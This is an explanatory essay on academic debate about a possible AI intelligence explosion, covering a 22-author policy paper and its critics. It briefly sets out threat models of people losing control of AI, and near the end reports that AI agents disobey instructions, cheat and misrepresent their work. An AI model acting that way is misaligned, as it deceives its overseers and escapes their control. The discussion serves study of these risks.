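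Fifteen participants, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. When Field and colleagues asked what would change their minds, participants suggested longer tasks, a model that an AI had trained by itself, and direct measurements of uplift inside frontier companies. METR's work at Anthropic a year later came close to such a measurement. The interviews predate that work and most of the progress of 2026, so some participants may have changed their minds since.

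### What each discipline asks for

Academics also disagree because their disciplines accept different kinds of evidence. Philosophers want to know exactly which premises the conclusion needs and why anyone should believe each of them. Chalmers set out the premises in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* and identified the proportionality thesis as the step that needed defending. In *Philosophical Studies*, Thorstad mainly complains that nobody has adequately justified the premises. Good's original argument doesn't meet the philosophers' standard, because he simply asserted that an explosion would follow.

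Anyone who accepts the assumptions of Ord's 2026 theorem about generation times has to accept its conclusion. But a proof can't show that real AI research satisfies those assumptions. Philosophical work on takeoff has this problem in general, because the disputed premises are about how research works. Philosophers can usually only identify these premises, not determine whether they are true.

Economists ask for a model that fits past growth and for estimates of its parameters. Jones's 1995 equation became standard because it fitted data that earlier growth models couldn't explain. The *American Economic Review* published a later study of how quickly ideas get harder to find. Takeoff models use the same equation, but existing estimates of its parameters are too imprecise to show whether progress would accelerate.

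*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* is among the most serious attempts to make the case by economists' standards. It gives mathematically precise conditions for explosive growth, but some of its results still depend on assumptions about how much research AI will automate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) lists it as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, a type of paper circulated for discussion before journal review. *AI 2027* is much further from meeting economists' standards, because no economist could estimate its assumed speed-ups from past growth.

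Machine-learning researchers ask for measurements that others can repeat, and they have received benchmarks of AI research ability well. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues, accepted PaperBench in 2025 and PostTrainBench in 2026. PaperBench tests whether AI can replicate published AI research. In 2026 the conference also planned a workshop on recursive self-improvement, so the subject is no longer as disreputable as some of the interviews suggest.

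METR's assessment of Anthropic fails this standard because nobody outside can repeat it without the company's data. Academics can check benchmarks, but they have to take this assessment largely on trust, even though it is much more relevant to takeoff than any benchmark.

### A joint paper from 22 authors

Chan and colleagues made the broadest attempt so far to address academics and governments together. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, at the University of Cambridge, published their paper on 28 September 2026. Its argument has four parts:

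1. AI is rapidly taking over AI research.
2. This could cause an intelligence explosion, if diminishing returns, shortages of computing power or data, hard-to-automate tasks and slow processes don't prevent it.
3. An explosion would bring forward AI's benefits, but society would have less time to adapt, people could lose control of AI, and a state or company could escape the usual checks on its power.
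4. Governments should therefore find out what is happening inside AI companies, develop ways to limit the pace, and prepare for the effects.

The main text explains the reasoning in plain language, and a supplement contains the mathematics, including the calculation of a tenfold speed-up within 17 months. This is a sensible format for both audiences, but policymakers will remember the speed-up figure, and most of them won't read the assumptions behind it.

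Most of the authors are computer scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, three of the most eminent people in the field. Hilary Greaves is a philosopher, Anton Korinek an economist and Christoph Winter a legal scholar. The paper lists company affiliations for four authors: Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark and Korinek of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. It lists Dawn Song under Berkeley, but Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, adds that she is also a vice president at Meta. Stan also says that the authors wrote in a personal capacity.

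The paper's 22 authors make the subject harder to dismiss as a fringe concern, but their views aren't 22 independent assessments, because some of them produced work that the paper relies on. Clark co-wrote the Anthropic report that supplies several of the figures on automation. Jeff Clune, another author, helped build the automated research system described in *Nature*. Davidson and Korinek co-wrote the growth model that the paper uses to argue that hard-to-automate tasks needn't prevent an explosion. Academics often cite their own work, but the evidence is a better guide for a sceptic than the number of authors.

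Despite the paper's more alarming passages, its main conclusion is only that an explosion is possible and consistent with the evidence, and it gives no probability. Chan and colleagues accept that AI doesn't yet contribute enough to research for an explosion, and that nobody has a precise way to tell when one has begun. They also allow that AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything, and that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

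They argue that governments should prepare anyway, because the stakes are high and there may be no time once an explosion starts. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people must make a vaccine and give it to each patient. Faster progress could therefore help attackers more than defenders.

How convincing this is depends on the policy. Standard reports on how much AI research companies have automated would be fairly cheap and would provide the data that academics lack, so a sceptic could support them without expecting an explosion. Almost everyone Field and colleagues interviewed favoured some form of transparency, but the interviewees were split on fixed "red lines" that would trigger a strong response. Limits on how quickly companies may improve their models would cost much more if the danger turned out not to be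 real. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such limits could also do harm if a government used them to slow every company except one it favoured.

*The Wall Street Journal* and *The Next Web* covered the paper when it came out, and *The Next Web*'s headline led with Hinton and Bengio. This coverage shows that the paper reached the public, but it doesn't show whether economists found the estimates persuasive. Academic journals usually take longer than two months to publish replies.

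### A city of minds, or a normal technology

Other academics have questioned the picture of an intelligence explosion. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science* in March 2026, James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argue that intelligence is social, and that the next explosion will grow like a city, from many people and AI agents working together, rather than from a single godlike mind.

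This is a strong objection to Good's lone ultraintelligent machine but a weak one to Chan and colleagues, who describe a workforce of millions of AI researchers. A society of machines could also improve very quickly. How quickly it improved would depend on how well its members divided the work, which is the problem Trammell raises about using many researchers at once.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, disagree more fundamentally. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, because people and institutions adapt slowly even when technology improves quickly.

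That is a strong argument against sudden economic change, but a weaker one against a takeoff inside an AI company, which can use a new model in its own research almost immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor consider recursive self-improvement, but they point out that developers already rely heavily on AI and expect its role to grow gradually, without a sudden moment when self-improvement begins. They may well be right, but AI's role at Anthropic seems to have grown without any such moment, and METR still estimates that the pace of progress there has doubled.

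Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument about reliability. Chan and colleagues admit that AI agents still disobey instructions, cheat, misrepresent their work and fail at some tasks altogether, and cite a February 2026 paper on reliability that Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote. If people have to keep checking everything agents do, human labour will limit the pace of research however many agents a company can run.
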